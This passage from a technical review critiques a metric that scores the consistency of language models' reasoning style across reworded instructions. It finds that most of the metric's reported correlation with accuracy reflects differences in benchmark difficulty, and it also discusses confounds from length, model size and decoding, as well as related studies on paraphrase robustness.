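where R₁ to R₄ are the responses to the four instructions. The researchers also report the three parts separately. A model's figure for a test is its average over the problems.

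Because CRS is an average over pairs, models that behave differently can get the same score. Suppose three of a model's four responses are identical and the fourth scores 0.4 against each of them. CRS is then (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4)/6, or 0.7. A model whose responses score 0.7 in every pair gets the same result. The first model may have switched methods under one instruction, while the second may have used one method with small changes of phrasing.

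### Templates and unrelated texts

Jang and colleagues compare their paragraph about analysing algorithms with the one on mathematical proofs and with five others. Of those five, two reuse the algorithm paragraph's sentence frames for another subject, and three differ from it in both style and subject.

| Comparison paragraph | Structurality | Lexicality | Coherence | RCScore | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
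| Mathematical proofs, same template | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.64 | High |
| Statistical models, same template | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | High |
| Optimisation, same template | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 | High |
| Excited social-media post about machine learning | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.28 | Low |
| Proof about infinite sets in topology | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.40 | Low |
| Solving a quadratic equation | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.39 | Low |

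The high scores are reasonable for a measure of style, since the paragraphs sound alike. But they cannot reflect a shared solution, because the paragraphs are about different things. CRS compares only responses to the same problem, so the equivalent case is a model that writes the same sentences around a different calculation, as in the egg example.

The Structurality figures are lower than the published formula should give. At least three of the six sentences in the paragraph on proofs have exactly the same grammar as their counterparts about algorithms. With correct pairing and consistent parsing, those three alone would bring the average to at least 0.5, but the reported value is 0.42. Either the software paired some sentences differently or it does not follow the formula exactly. Anyone repeating the study would need to check the released code.

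The Coherence figures are a bigger problem, because unrelated texts score nearly as high as templated ones. The social-media post has a Coherence of 0.73, which makes up almost nine-tenths of its total score. Order, position and continuity cannot exceed 1, so the semantic match must be at least 0.87 for the post and at least 0.90 for the quadratic equation.

Such values are unremarkable if the semantic match is an uncorrected BERTScore. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used BERTScore, with the same underlying language model as Jang and colleagues, to compare models' answers to Reddit questions with human replies. Correctly matched pairs averaged about 85 to 87 per cent. Shuffling the answers so that each went with the wrong question lowered the scores by only one to three percentage points.

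*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, describes this narrow range and proposes a correction:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the average for random pairs of sentences. If b is 0.84, a semantic match of 0.87 becomes 0.19, and the content penalty becomes 0.04. The Coherence of the social-media post would drop from 0.73 to about 0.03. Rescaling leaves BERTScore's own rankings unchanged, but Coherence combines the semantic match with other quantities, so the correction could change which models look more consistent.

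All the Coherence averages in the main results, across ten models and both decoding settings, lie between 0.25 and 0.69, below the values for the unrelated paragraphs. Length may be part of the reason, since a long solution has more chunks that can be out of order than a short paragraph does. Under partly random decoding, 22 of the 40 overall CRS averages are no higher than the 0.40 that Jang and colleagues rate as low for the topology paragraph. Under greedy decoding, three are. CRS has no fixed meaning across kinds of text, so a value of 0.40 does not mean that a model's solutions are as different as a text on algorithms and a text on topology. It may still rank models that answer the same test.

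### Human judgement, weights, length and layout

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare RCScore with human judgements. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses for similarity of meaning and of form, and compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures. Ratings of meaning correlated with ROUGE-L (0.53) and with measures of overall grammar. Ratings of form correlated most with whether both responses used lists (0.59), and also with length (0.41) and headings (0.39).

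This complicates the idea that RCScore measures style. A measure of shared wording partly captures content, because people who answer the same question in similar words are often making similar points. The templated paragraphs are unusual because they were written to separate wording from content. RCScore also doesn't directly measure the lists and headings that people notice most, although the ratings were for open-ended questions, and readers of mathematical solutions may notice other things.

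The equal weights are another untested choice, as Jang and colleagues note. On GSM8K under greedy decoding, Gemma 3-4B and Qwen 2.5-7B tie with an overall score of 0.57. Qwen scores higher on vocabulary (0.76 to 0.73) and Gemma on organisation (0.54 to 0.49), so different weights could put either model first.

Response length can affect the score even when the model solves the problem the same way. Suppose a model writes a 100-word solution under one instruction, and under another writes the same 100 words followed by a 100-word check of the answer. ROUGE-L is 2 × 100/(100 + 200), or 0.67, although the second response contains all of the first. Rewording a prompt can change length by more than this. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), rewording prompts for open-ended questions changed the median response length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original.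 Those rewordings were more drastic than changing a command to a question.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that several similarity measures vary with length and concluded that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ. When Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length, the largest gap between models in one version of BERTScore fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. Jang and colleagues do not report response lengths or adjust for them, so some of the differences in CRS could be due to how much the models write.

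The shared format could raise or lower similarity scores. If every response includes the labels "Solution" and "Answer", they add a little similarity unrelated to the problem. When a model follows the format under some instructions but not others, its responses score as less similar, even if the solution is the same.

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) shows how large such lapses can be. Eight models were asked to classify news stories and return the result in a strict data format. Qwen 2.5-7B produced usable formatting 99 per cent of the time with the original instruction and 31 per cent with one paraphrase, although its classifications mostly stayed the same. It also has the lowest average CRS of the ten models in Jang and colleagues' study under partly random decoding. Trouble with the format might have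 contributed to that score, but Jang and colleagues used a simpler format that would have been easier to follow.

### Comparing meanings or answers instead

A common alternative is to convert each whole response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the cosine between the two lists. This can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but it is less suited to measuring style. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with judged meaning and at 0.14 with judged form, and the correlation with form was not statistically significant.

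Embeddings also tend to rate any two texts on the same topic as similar, a drawback when every response is about the same problem. BERTScore, which uses embeddings of individual words, has a similar weakness. In *TRACE-TS* (2026), a study of models that explain what sensor data reveal about people's activities, nearly all BERTScores for the explanations fell between 89 and 96 per cent. Correct and incorrect cases differed by at most 0.56 percentage points. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses embeddings to measure variety among written solutions but warns that the resulting score is not a percentage of distinct reasoning strategies.

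Researchers who care mainly about the answer can compare answers directly. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses two such measures. Pairwise consistency is 1 if two prompts lead to the same answer and 0 otherwise. Setwise consistency is 1 only if every version of the prompt leads to the same answer. If three responses to the egg problem give 12 and one gives 7, three of the six pairs agree, so the average pairwise consistency is 0.5 and the setwise consistency is 0. The responses' Lexicality would still be above 0.9 if they shared their other words. Comparing answers detects the change that RCScore misses, but it provides no information about method.

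### Reasoning models

The ten models in Jang and colleagues' study write a solution and an answer in one text of at most 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. The chain of thought is often much longer than 2,048 tokens and may try several approaches. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated RCScore or CRS for reasoning models.

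The closest work is *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026). It compares the steps that six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, showed to the user when given the same problems in seven languages. One score measured whether the steps had the same content, and another measured whether they came in the same order. A third used embeddings to measure how similar the whole responses were. The main analyses cover only pairs in which both responses were correct.

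Whole-response similarity was a poor guide to whether the steps matched. Of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity, 52 to 67 per cent were outside the top quarter for step-content similarity. Bilingual readers rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 120 pairs. Their ratings correlated with step-content similarity at 0.37 for English and Chinese and 0.44 for English and Spanish, but barely correlated with whole-response similarity. When readers noted a difference, it was usually in missing steps, level of detail or order, and seldom in wording.

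The researchers also paraphrased questions in English, about 100 from each of three tests, and gave them to two of the models. The steps matched better than they did across languages, but the two kinds of score still differed. Between 41 and 60 per cent of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity were outside the top quarter for step content. This is the closest available evidence on whether a general similarity score can stand in for a comparison of methods, and it suggests that such a score often cannot. It does not directly test RCScore, which includes some information about order and grammar that a single embedding lacks.

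Sun and colleagues make no claim about the models' hidden reasoning. Other studies of reasoning models have compared only final answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested whether long reasoning made answers more stable when questions were paraphrased. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut reasoning traces short, had the models regenerate the rest, and recorded whether they reached the same answer.

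Extending CRS to reasoning models would mean choosing whether to compare their reasoning traces or their final answers, and the full trace is not always available. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking return the full trace separately from the answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returns a summary. A model might try a different approach under each instruction but present the same solution every time, so its answers would look consistent even though its traces did not. Comparing summaries adds another difficulty, because their wording may reflect how the developer produces them more than how the model solved the problem.

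## The correlation with accuracy across models and benchmarks

Jang and colleagues' hypothesis about reasoning depends on the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Their published tables show that most of this correlation reflects the difference between easy and hard tests. When models take the same test, the more consistent ones still tend to be more accurate, but the relation is much weaker.

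### The study and its result

The ten models belong to three families: Google's Gemma 3 (with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion). Jang and colleagues tested each model on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Two were GSM8K and the 2024 AIME. The others were MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems between those two in difficulty, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests advanced science. GPQA-Diamond is normally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the answer options to better measure pure reasoning. Without the options, the models answered only about 4 per cent of the questions correctly.

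Each combination of model and benchmark gives one accuracy figure, averaged over the four instructions, and one CRS figure. Across these 40 points, Pearson's r was 0.66 with partly random decoding and 0.73 with greedy decoding. Spearman's ρ was almost the same (0.65 and 0.73), so the result does not depend on a few extreme values. If the 40 points were independent and CRS were unrelated to accuracy, a Pearson correlation of at least 0.66 would occur by chance about three times in a million, and one of at least 0.73 less than once in ten million.

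Jang and colleagues call similarity between a model's responses "a robust indicator of better task performance". This is a claim about models, but the 40 points differ by benchmark as well as by model.

### Easy tests and hard tests

The calculations from here on use the averages in the study's tables and do not appear in the paper. Pooling all 40 points reproduces the published correlations. The next table separates the benchmarks.

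| Benchmark | Average consistency, greedy | Average accuracy, greedy | r across the ten models, greedy | r across the ten models, partly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.46 | 4.4% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| AIME | 0.48 | 15.0% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | 0.56 | 61.0% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.60 | 88.7% | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Average consistency and average accuracy rise together from the hardest benchmark to the easiest. Across the four benchmarks, the correlation between these averages (r) is 0.998 with greedy decoding and 0.99 with partly random decoding. Across the ten models on a single benchmark, r is lower than the published value in every case but one. The exception is MATH-500 with partly random decoding, where r is 0.71, slightly above the published 0.66.

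The top of the formula for r, known as the covariance when divided by the number of cases, shows how much each kind of difference contributes. It splits exactly into two parts:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ(x̄ᵦ − x̄)(ȳᵦ − ȳ) + Σ(x − x̄ᵦ)(y − ȳᵦ)

Here x is consistency, y is accuracy, and x̄ᵦ and ȳᵦ are their averages for each point's benchmark. The part with only averages captures differences between benchmarks, and the other part captures differences between models on the same benchmark. With greedy decoding, differences between benchmarks account for 76.5 of the total of 82.9, or 92 per cent. With partly random decoding, they account for 88 per cent.

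The published r can also be written as a weighted sum of a correlation between benchmarks and a correlation within them:

0.732 = 0.677 × 0.998 + 0.148 × 0.382

The weights depend on how much the benchmarks differ. Accuracy ranges from 4 to 89 per cent across the four benchmarks, so 96 per cent of its variance lies between benchmarks, and the within-benchmark correlation gets very little weight. The published figure would still have been about 0.68 if that correlation had been zero, and 0.53 if it had been −1, with consistency ranking the models in exactly the wrong order on every benchmark.

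Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed that such a correlation can be misleading about the members of the groups. In the 1930 US census, states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was +0.12. Foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate, but they tended to live in states where literacy was high.

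In Jang and colleagues' study, the benchmarks correspond to the states. The comparison isn't exact, since the 40 points are not purely benchmark averages, but the same mistake is possible. Although models write more uniformly on easy tests, the model that writes more uniformly on a given test is not necessarily the better solver.

The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. Easy problems also have shorter and more conventional solutions, and a long solution to a hard problem is more likely to reach the 2,048-token limit and be cut off before the answer. Any of these differences could lower both consistency and accuracy, even if the model's ability stayed the same.

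The correlation across benchmarks may still be useful. A developer with a new set of problems and no answer key might use low consistency as a sign that the problems are hard for a model. But this would measure the difficulty of the problems rather than the model's reasoning ability, and a correlation based on four benchmarks is weak evidence that it would work.

### Models on the same test

A modest positive association remains when models are compared only with others on the same benchmark. The pooled correlation across the four benchmarks is 0.38 with greedy decoding and 0.44 with partly random decoding. All eight correlations for individual benchmarks are positive, which would be unlikely if there were no relation, but each one is uncertain. With ten models, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. Only MATH-500 reaches that level, and it barely does so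 with greedy decoding.

Vocabulary similarity correlates with accuracy somewhat more strongly than the overall score does, as it did in the published figures for greedy decoding. Its pooled correlation within benchmarks is 0.49 with greedy decoding.

A simpler test of the proxy is to take two models on the same benchmark, guess that the more consistent one is more accurate, and count how often the guess is right. With greedy decoding, it is right in 105 of 172 comparisons, excluding ties, or 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On the AIME, it is right 22 times and wrong 21 times. With partly random decoding, it is right 71 per cent of the time across the four benchmarks. Consistency is therefore worse at identifying the more accurate model under greedy decoding, even though the published correlation is higher there.

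The AIME result is due in large part to Gemma 3-12B. Under greedy decoding, it is the most consistent model on that benchmark but also the least accurate, getting one problem in 30 right under every instruction. GSM8K has a different kind of exception. The table lists each family's GSM8K results under greedy decoding, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Consistency | Accuracy (%) |
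|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 0.56, 0.63, 0.67 | 79.2, 84.9, 93.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B, 32B, 72B) | 0.59, 0.57, 0.53, 0.52 | 84.6, 89.5, 92.7, 92.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.57, 0.57, 0.74 | 85.7, 90.3, 94.4 |

In the Llama family, consistency rises with accuracy, but in the Qwen family it falls with each increase in accuracy. Someone who chose a Qwen model for this kind of problem by its consistency would pick the least accurate of the four. Neither trend holds with partly random decoding, where the most accurate Llama model is the least consistent of its family and the Qwen consistency scores fall and then rise again.

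A single model can substantially raise or lower these correlations. Without Gemma 3-12B, the greedy correlation on the AIME rises from 0.13 to 0.53 and the pooled correlation from 0.38 to 0.57. Excluding it is arguably justified because its greedy accuracy also fell on MATH-500, from 72.1 to 52.6 per cent, while its consistency rose from 0.46 to 0.63. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat the same phrases in a loop. If the loop ran to the token limit, the model would produce similar text under every instruction and never give an answer, but the paper does not include the responses needed to confirm this.

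However, dropping a different model, Gemma 3-27B, weakens the proxy on GSM8K. Gemma is the most consistent and most accurate of the ten models on that benchmark, and without it the greedy correlation falls from 0.28 to about −0.04.

### Noise in the scores

The AIME's small size also makes its results unreliable. A model with a one in five chance of solving each problem would average six correct answers out of 30, but by chance it could easily get anywhere from two to ten, or 7 to 33 per cent. Under greedy decoding, the ten models' averages run from 3.3 to 27.5 per cent, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance. Averaging over four instructions helps only a little, because the problems are the same each time.

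Noise of this kind usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.7 and the consistency scores a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.45. Some of the within-benchmark figures may therefore be lower than the true correlations.

Averaging each model's scores over all four benchmarks reduces the noise and leaves ten points, one per model. Across these points, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.71 for greedy decoding and 0.61 for partly random decoding. This is the study's best evidence that more consistent models are more accurate. With only ten points, though, the estimates are imprecise, and a conventional 95 per cent interval for the greedy figure runs from about 0.14 to 0.93. The scores are also averaged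 over very different tests, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well consistency would predict accuracy on any one of them.

The number of models, ten, is also a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of points, 40. The published significance tests treat each combination of model and benchmark as a separate case, but every model appears four times and every benchmark ten times. If Gemma 3-27B has an unusually uniform style, that affects four points. Models within a family share training methods and probably much of their data, so even the ten models are not fully independent.

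### Size and family

A larger model might be both more accurate and more uniform in style without either trait causing the other. The tables allow a rough check on how much of the correlation could be due to model size.

Across the ten models' averages, accuracy correlates more strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (0.79 with greedy decoding and 0.76 with partly random decoding) than with consistency (0.71 and 0.61). Controlling for size in the same way lowers the correlations between consistency and accuracy to 0.50 and 0.38. Both are still positive, but with so few models, neither is clearly different from zero.

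Size also predicts accuracy better than consistency does on the pairwise test. The larger of two models is more accurate on a given benchmark 77 per cent of the time with greedy decoding and 78 per cent with partly random decoding, compared with 61 and 71 per cent for consistency. A model's size is often public, while CRS requires four responses to every problem. Consistency might still help with models whose size is secret, or with models of the same size, but the study contains too few same-size models to test the second case.

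About nine-tenths of the covariance between the models' averages under greedy decoding comes from differences within families, where models differ most obviously in size. The Llama models contribute more than half of the covariance, and the four Qwen models about 5 per cent. The strength of the relation across models would therefore depend heavily on which families were included.

Model family affects consistency independently of accuracy. With greedy decoding, the Gemma models average 0.55 for consistency and the Qwen models 0.51, although their average accuracy is almost identical (43.4 and 43.9 per cent). The effect also depends on the subject. Of the ten models, the three Gemma models have the highest consistency scores on MATH-500 but the lowest on GPQA-Diamond, even though Gemma 3-27B is the second most accurate model on GPQA-Diamond. If consistency reflected a general ability to reason,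 this reversal between mathematics and science would be unexpected. A simpler explanation would be that the Gemma models learned a particular way of writing mathematical solutions.

### Changing only the decoding

The two decoding settings provide a natural experiment because the models, problems and instructions are the same in both. Moving from partly random to greedy decoding raises average consistency from 0.40 to 0.52, a large change given that most scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Average accuracy barely changes, from 42.2 to 42.3 per cent. If Gemma 3-12B is excluded, average accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points.

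Jang and colleagues take a more favourable view, pointing out that greedy decoding gave most models higher accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. They link this to the rise in consistency. But if accuracy had followed the line fitted to the 40 greedy points, a 0.12 rise in consistency would have come with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in accuracy.

Changes in consistency and accuracy are only weakly correlated across the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation is −0.17, or 0.23 without Gemma 3-12B. GSM8K is an exception, with a correlation of 0.75 across all ten models. Qwen 2.5-7B had the largest gains on that benchmark in both measures, with consistency rising from 0.33 to 0.57 and accuracy from 86.0 to 89.5 per cent.

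A likely reason is that a random draw can both change a solution's wording and spoil its arithmetic. Models more vulnerable to such draws would lose consistency and accuracy together when decoding is partly random, and recover both under greedy decoding. Low consistency would then indicate how much randomness was disrupting the model, which is not the same as a lack of reasoning ability.

Consistency is also less stable than accuracy when the decoding method changes. The ten models' average consistency scores with partly random and greedy decoding correlate at 0.69, while their average accuracies correlate at 0.83, even with Gemma 3-12B included. Qwen 2.5-7B ranks last in consistency with partly random decoding and sixth with greedy decoding. A model's ranking should not depend so much on the decoding method if consistency is a lasting property of the model.

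### No comparison with repeated prompts

Researchers can't tell how much the instruction matters without knowing how much a model's responses vary when the instruction stays the same. Jang and colleagues do not report this baseline. Suppose two models both have a CRS of 0.40 with partly random decoding, but responses to an identical prompt have an average similarity of 0.42 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. Changing the instruction has almost no effect on the first model's writing but changes the second's a great deal, even though the two are equally consistent by CRS.

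Subtracting the similarity across instructions from the similarity across repeats would separate these cases, giving a gap of 0.02 for one model and 0.30 for the other. The argument for the proxy is about how a model responds to new wording, which this gap measures more directly than CRS alone.

Recent models differ widely in how consistently they repeat their answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered survey questions on behalf of described respondents, responding to each prompt ten times at a low temperature of 0.2. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the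 other. These scores compare chosen answers, and the wording of a long solution would probably vary more.

Greedy decoding largely avoids the problem because its baseline should be close to 1, so the greedy scores are the better test of whether resisting changes in the instruction goes with accuracy. Within benchmarks, they correlate more weakly with accuracy than the scores from partly random decoding do. This suggests that some of the correlation under partly random decoding comes from how variable a model's output is in general rather than from how it handles a change of instruction.

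### Later studies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the CRS analysis on models released that year. The closest available work is *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026), which tested seven somewhat older models on 975 questions from four sets. It gave each model the same prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the responses using BERTScore. This is the kind of same-prompt baseline that the earlier study lacked, although BERTScore captures similarity of meaning more than style.

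The similarity of a model's responses correlated with its accuracy at 0.57 across 28 combinations of model and question set. Şenol and colleagues warn that these combinations are not fully independent. Only about 31 per cent of the covariance lies between the question sets, so differences in difficulty between the sets do not explain most of the correlation. Within each set, the correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K, 0.54 for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), 0.30 for StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps) and 0.71 for a set the researchers wrote.

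Most of this correlation depends on the two smallest models, Qwen 2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-2, which were generally less accurate and more variable than the other five. Without them, the correlation is close to zero on GSM8K and MMLU and −0.09 on StrategyQA, and it stays high (0.78) only on the researchers' own set. Similarity of wording seems to have been useful for telling weak models from strong ones, but not much use for ranking the strong ones.

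The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the token limit may have cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. Most models were limited to 256 tokens per response, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 55 per cent on GSM8K's primary-school problems. The researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were being cut off and raised its limit.

The same data weakly suggest that text similarity carries information beyond accuracy. The researchers also measured robustness, the share of a model's correct answers that stayed correct after rewording. Similarity correlated with robustness at 0.64, or about 0.44 after controlling for accuracy. But Phi-2 had the lowest robustness on all four question sets and the lowest or second-lowest similarity on each, so one weak model may account for much of the correlation.

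Other studies compare final answers rather than wording. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) gave five small models medical questions in five prompt styles and found no clear positive relation between consistency and accuracy. Gemma 2 had the most consistent answers on all three tests but was the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models. With so few models, that ordering could easily be due to chance, and the responses were too short to contain any reasoning. By contrast, *Same Question, Different Answers* found that the more accurate of nine models gave fewer conflicting answers to reworded MATH-500 problems, although a model that is nearly always right can rarely give conflicting answers.

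Repeating Jang and colleagues' analysis on current models would require harder problems, because when every model gets nearly everything right, their accuracies hardly differ and consistency has little to predict. Half of the ten models they tested already scored between 90 and 95 per cent on GSM8K under greedy decoding, and leading models now solve problems far harder than those on the AIME.

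## Studies of answers to reworded questions

The argument for style consistency assumes that a pattern-matching model depends on the wording of the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested this assumption only lightly, because they changed the instruction and left every problem in its original words. Other researchers have paraphrased the problems and checked whether the final answers stayed the same. A model that can solve a problem only in the wording it learned should fail on a paraphrase.

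These studies show whether models that answer reworded questions consistently are also more capable, and how a consistency score can mislead. They cannot settle whether consistent style indicates reasoning ability, because they do not measure how a solution is written. In some of them, the whole response is one word or an option number, so there is no style to measure.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

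*Same Question, Different Answers* reports tests of 13 models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question several times (about eight on average for GSM8K). They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They used deterministic decoding to rule out random variation.

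A model's average accuracy across all the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of its accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23 per cent of questions, the most common result across the wordings (correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, declined) differed from the result for the original wording.

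One of the highest rates of instability, 23.1 per cent, came from the small model Qwen 3-1.7B on TruthfulQA. The published percentages imply that it answered 65 of the 385 original questions correctly. Going by the most common result, it lost 22 of those correct answers and gained 22 others. On another 45 questions it switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, so about half of the changes did not involve a correct answer.

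The paper also reports how often a model gave conflicting results within one set of wordings, with a maximum of 47 per cent of sets. Its more detailed tables imply a maximum of about 65 per cent.

Two further measures bound a model's performance. A model is "right at least once" on a question if it answers at least one wording correctly, and "right every time" if it answers all of them correctly. The table compares each model's accuracy on the original wording with the share of questions it got right every time.

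| Model | GSM8K, original (%) | GSM8K, every time (%) | MATH-500, original (%) | MATH-500, every time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B with long reasoning | 95.9 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 93.2 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | 77.8 | 39.3 | 30.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3-0.6B | 62.7 | 22.2 | 58.9 | 38.0 |

More accurate models generally answered more questions correctly every time they were asked, and letting a model reason at length improved both accuracy and consistency. This fits the idea that greater ability makes models more stable, at least in their answers.

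In some cases, models answered about 30 per cent more of the questions correctly at least once across different wordings than they did in the original wording. The researchers interpreted this as knowledge that the original wording failed to bring out, since lucky guesses are unlikely on open-ended questions. They tried to recover it by having models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. Much of the effect came from the model attempting more questions.

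When GSM8K problems were reworded, GPT-3.5 missed about 7 per cent of those it had originally solved, but it also solved 37 per cent of those it had originally missed, again going by the most common result. A model that had only memorised the original text would not be expected to do better with new text. Sensitivity to wording is therefore not the same as memorisation, although it may still reflect looser pattern matching.

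### The arithmetic of being right every time

A more accurate model will nearly always be right every time on more questions, even if it handles rewording no better than another model. If a model has a chance p of answering any one wording correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of answering k wordings correctly is

P(right every time) = pᵏ

With six paraphrases of each question, a model that is 95 per cent accurate would answer all six correctly for 74 per cent of questions, while a model that is 86 per cent accurate would do so for only 40 per cent, so a nine-point gap in accuracy would become a 34-point gap in apparent consistency.

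GPT-4.1's errors on reworded GSM8K questions were concentrated on particular problems. The model averaged 89.7 per cent accuracy across the wordings, with about nine wordings per problem. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered every wording correctly on roughly 38 per cent of problems, but it did so on 70 per cent.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) compares a model to a child who gets a word problem wrong. The child may have misunderstood the words or may be unable to do the sum, and one wrong answer is not enough to tell which. Paraphrasing the problem helps to separate the two because it changes the words but not the sum.

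Their measure is the probability that two paraphrases of the same problem are both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly:

P_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

where θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, and the average runs over the problems. Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate. If it always succeeds on four problems in five and always fails on the fifth, P_C is 1, and rewording explains none of its errors. If it gets four paraphrases in five right on every problem, P_C is 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy.

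The floor of P_C rises with accuracy, reaching 0.905 for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, so comparing P_C between models of different accuracy is risky. Srikanth and colleagues tested models on 7,782 human-written, hand-checked paraphrases of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems. No model was both highly accurate and highly consistent.

Accuracy sets no such minimum for style consistency, because a model can word correct solutions in many ways. This arithmetic therefore does not explain the correlation between style consistency and accuracy across models and benchmarks, though that correlation may have other problems.

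A permutation test can separate real clustering of a model's errors from the consistency that its accuracy alone would produce. Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each and gets three of the 12 answers wrong, all on the same question. It is right every time on three of the four questions, or 75 per cent. If the test repeatedly shuffles the 12 results among the questions at random, that share averages 38 per cent. Shuffling doesn't change the model's accuracy, so the difference between 75 and 38 measures how strongly its errors cluster.

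For *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) collected nine models' judgements of mathematical theorems and ran this test on eight of the models. They took 50 theorems from Mathlib, the library of mathematics written in Lean, and reworded each in up to eight ways, such as using a synonym, reversing a comparison or spelling out a definition. The models had to reply TRUE or FALSE. Their accuracy ranged from 86.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The share of theorems a model judged correctly in every wording ranged from 50 per cent for Haiku to 82 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o.

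After 10,000 shuffles for each model, differences in accuracy alone predicted a spread of 40 points between the models, more than enough to produce the actual spread of 32. Still, the share of theorems that the models got right every time was about 9 points higher than shuffling predicted, a statistically significant difference for six of the eight models in this analysis. A model that failed one form of a theorem was more likely to fail another form of it. The simplest explanation is that some theorems are harder than others, which would make failures cluster whether or not a model reasons.

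### Theorems the models know

Thomas and Thomas also measured how often a model that judged a theorem correctly in the standard form got it wrong in at least one reworded form. This measure did not penalise models for theorems they had never understood. To compare all the models on the same theorems, they then kept only the 43 that every model had judged correctly in the standard form. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on 4.7 per cent of them and Haiku on 41.9 per cent.

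This controls for the difficulty of the theorems, but the chance of a changed answer still accumulates over the rewordings. A rate of 41.9 per cent over six rewordings would result if each one independently changed the answer about 9 per cent of the time. A rate of 4.7 per cent corresponds to less than 1 per cent for each. The gap between the two models is real and large, but Haiku still handled most individual rewordings correctly.

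The result held in two further checks. On 84 theorems from a larger set, the rates were 9.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7 per cent for Haiku. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each statement, Haiku reliably failed some rewording of 35.4 per cent of the theorems it knew. Including unreliable failures raised that figure by only about two percentage points, so random variation explains little of the effect. Most of the other models were too close together to rank.

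A model's stability also depended on the kind of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7 per cent of the statements that reversed a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. When a definition replaced a term, GPT-4o failed 10 per cent and Sonnet 6 per cent. A single consistency score does not show these differences, and which model looks more stable can depend on the paraphrases chosen.

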